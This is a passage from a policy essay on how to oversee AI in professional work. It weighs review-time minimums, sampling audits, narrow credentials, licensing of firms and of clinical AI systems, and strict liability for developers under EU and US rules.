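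A caseload limit is easier to enforce than a duty to pay attention. After reports that overworked laboratory technicians were missing cervical cancers, the US Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a limit of 100 smear slides a day for each technician. When software later began to pick out the parts of a slide worth looking at, regulators decided that a slide checked only in those parts would count as half a slide toward the limit. A limit also makes it easier for employees to reject AI work, because they can refuse to hurry without seeming slow.

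A fixed minimum review time may stop being worthwhile as the AI improves. In the earlier review-time model, seven minutes of review costs $35 and catches half the errors. If 5 percent of files contain a $20,000 error, the review prevents $500 of damage per file. Once fewer than about one file in 290 contains an error, the review costs more than it saves. Legislators would therefore need to revisit the minimum, and licence holders would have a reason to defend it. The rule also cannot ensure that reviewers spend the seven minutes checking the file.

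Reviewing only a sample of cases can allow closer scrutiny of each one, but its value depends on who does the checking. Before the Utah results, for example, Doctronic said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time, according to Fortune (2026). Its own physicians then agreed with only 91 percent of the system's refill recommendations at first review. The two figures may count agreement differently, which is a reason for a regulator to set the method. The severity of disagreements should also be published. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Doctronic has rated its system's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

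Accounting already has something close to this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of audits of listed American companies and publishes how often the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. The rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The board picks risky audits, so these rates don't represent all audits, but companies and investors can use them to compare firms.

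Sampling works poorly for rare, high-stakes work. If a board checks all 50 designs an engineer seals in a year and finds nothing wrong, the engineer's true error rate could still be as high as about one in 17.

In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lauri Lovén suggests redesigning the credential. A narrow credential could certify that a person can use a particular AI workflow, just as an airline pilot needs a type rating for each kind of large aircraft as well as a pilot's licence. Regulators could also audit the workflow itself, as happens under European market rules for investment research. A narrow credential would help people catch errors if the training taught them how a particular system tends to fail. But while an aircraft type stays much the same for decades, AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a radiologist might have to requalify repeatedly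 or hold a rating for a system that no longer exists.

Lovén's other credential carries strict liability, which gives the signer a strong reason to check but does not by itself help anyone find subtle errors.

### Licensing firms and AI systems

Licensing the firm suits work in which no one person controls the result. England's regulator took this approach when it authorised Garfield to recover small debts, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for letting companies provide legal services. A regulator can fine a company more than an employee, and can order it to run tests that no individual could afford. But the same firm sells the work and decides how carefully to check it, so the licence does not make the checks independent. A firm with few assets can also close after a disaster and leave its clients with nobody to sue.

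The most fully worked-out proposal to license the AI itself comes from Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, with Ateev Mehrotra as a fourth author. They focus on generative AI because it has a much wider range of uses than the narrow medical tools that the FDA was set up to approve. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the licence would work:

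1. The AI passes tests of defined skills, similar to doctors' board exams.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, a stage comparable to a doctor's residency.
3. It receives a licence for particular functions and patients, with a set degree of autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, and can switch the AI off if its results fall below a threshold.
5. The developer repeats the tests every year and reports clinical results to a digital licensing board, which can demand changes or suspend the licence.

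The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a restricted or high-risk AI, and liability would shift to the developer as the AI gained independence. On paper at least, this avoids blaming a clinician who has little control. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Bressman thinks Utah has already, in effect, given a medical licence to a non-human.

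Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel supported the approach in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI should have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. A federal office funded by developer fees would certify it. Bergman's main argument for autonomy is that AI that only assists clinicians cannot expand care beyond what existing clinicians can supervise, and the country is short of tens of thousands of physicians.

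The exam would not hold back many systems, because language models have been achieving passing scores on medical licensing questions since 2023. The supervised period matters more, and an AI is easier to test during it than a person. Showing with reasonable confidence that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive cases without one. A popular AI service could handle that many in a few weeks, and every copy of the system would behave much like the one regulators tested until the developer updated it.

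A licensing board would find it harder to discipline an AI than a doctor. Suspending one doctor means that perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another, but suspending an AI that treats half a million people would leave all of them without a provider on the same day, so the board may hesitate even when there is strong evidence against it. A software fix could reach every patient just as quickly, so boards would probably order many fixes and few suspensions.

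In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the flexibility of licensing AI, but they doubt whether boards could develop the necessary expertise and think it is still unresolved who would answer for errors. The American Medical Association goes further, answering the title question of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI".

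Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to comparing AI agents with clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports his reasons: an agent is a product sold for profit, and it can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Sharfstein wants independent checks on developers' claims and rules on the conditions of use. An agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs might be trustworthy when a patient's own doctor recommends it, but much less so when anyone can download it.

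The effect of AI licensing on oversight depends heavily on who writes the law. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, an AI must qualify for each extension of its scope. The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would also license AI, but it would create a board of technologists and clinicians that could restrict what AI may do only by a two-thirds vote, so a minority of the board could block a safety rule.

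### Making developers pay

Instead of requiring a licence, strict liability would make the developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The European Union has moved in this direction with its revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and an injured person need not prove that the maker was negligent. In the United States, senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to let people sue AI developers under product liability law.

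Making developers liable gives the incentive to reduce errors to the party best able to do so, since a developer can fix a fault for every user at once. But victims still have to discover the harm. Under the European rules they must also show that the product was defective, and a system that is wrong once in 1,000 answers may not count as defective. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. If a chatbot drafted an invalid will and a family lost a house as a result, the family would probably get nothing under these rules.

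Strict liability could also shut out people who now get no legal help. If 1 percent of legal documents contained a $20,000 error, a developer that paid for every error would have to charge about $200 a document, which would end most free tools. How much a developer owes also depends on how courts measure the loss. If a free chatbot overlooks a good defence to a $2,000 debt claim, the debtor is $2,000 worse off than with competent advice, but no worse off than with the default judgment they would otherwise have received. Ordinary damages rules use the comparison with competent advice, so legislators who want free tools for people without lawyers might have to cap developers' liability, which would leave some of those people uncompensated.
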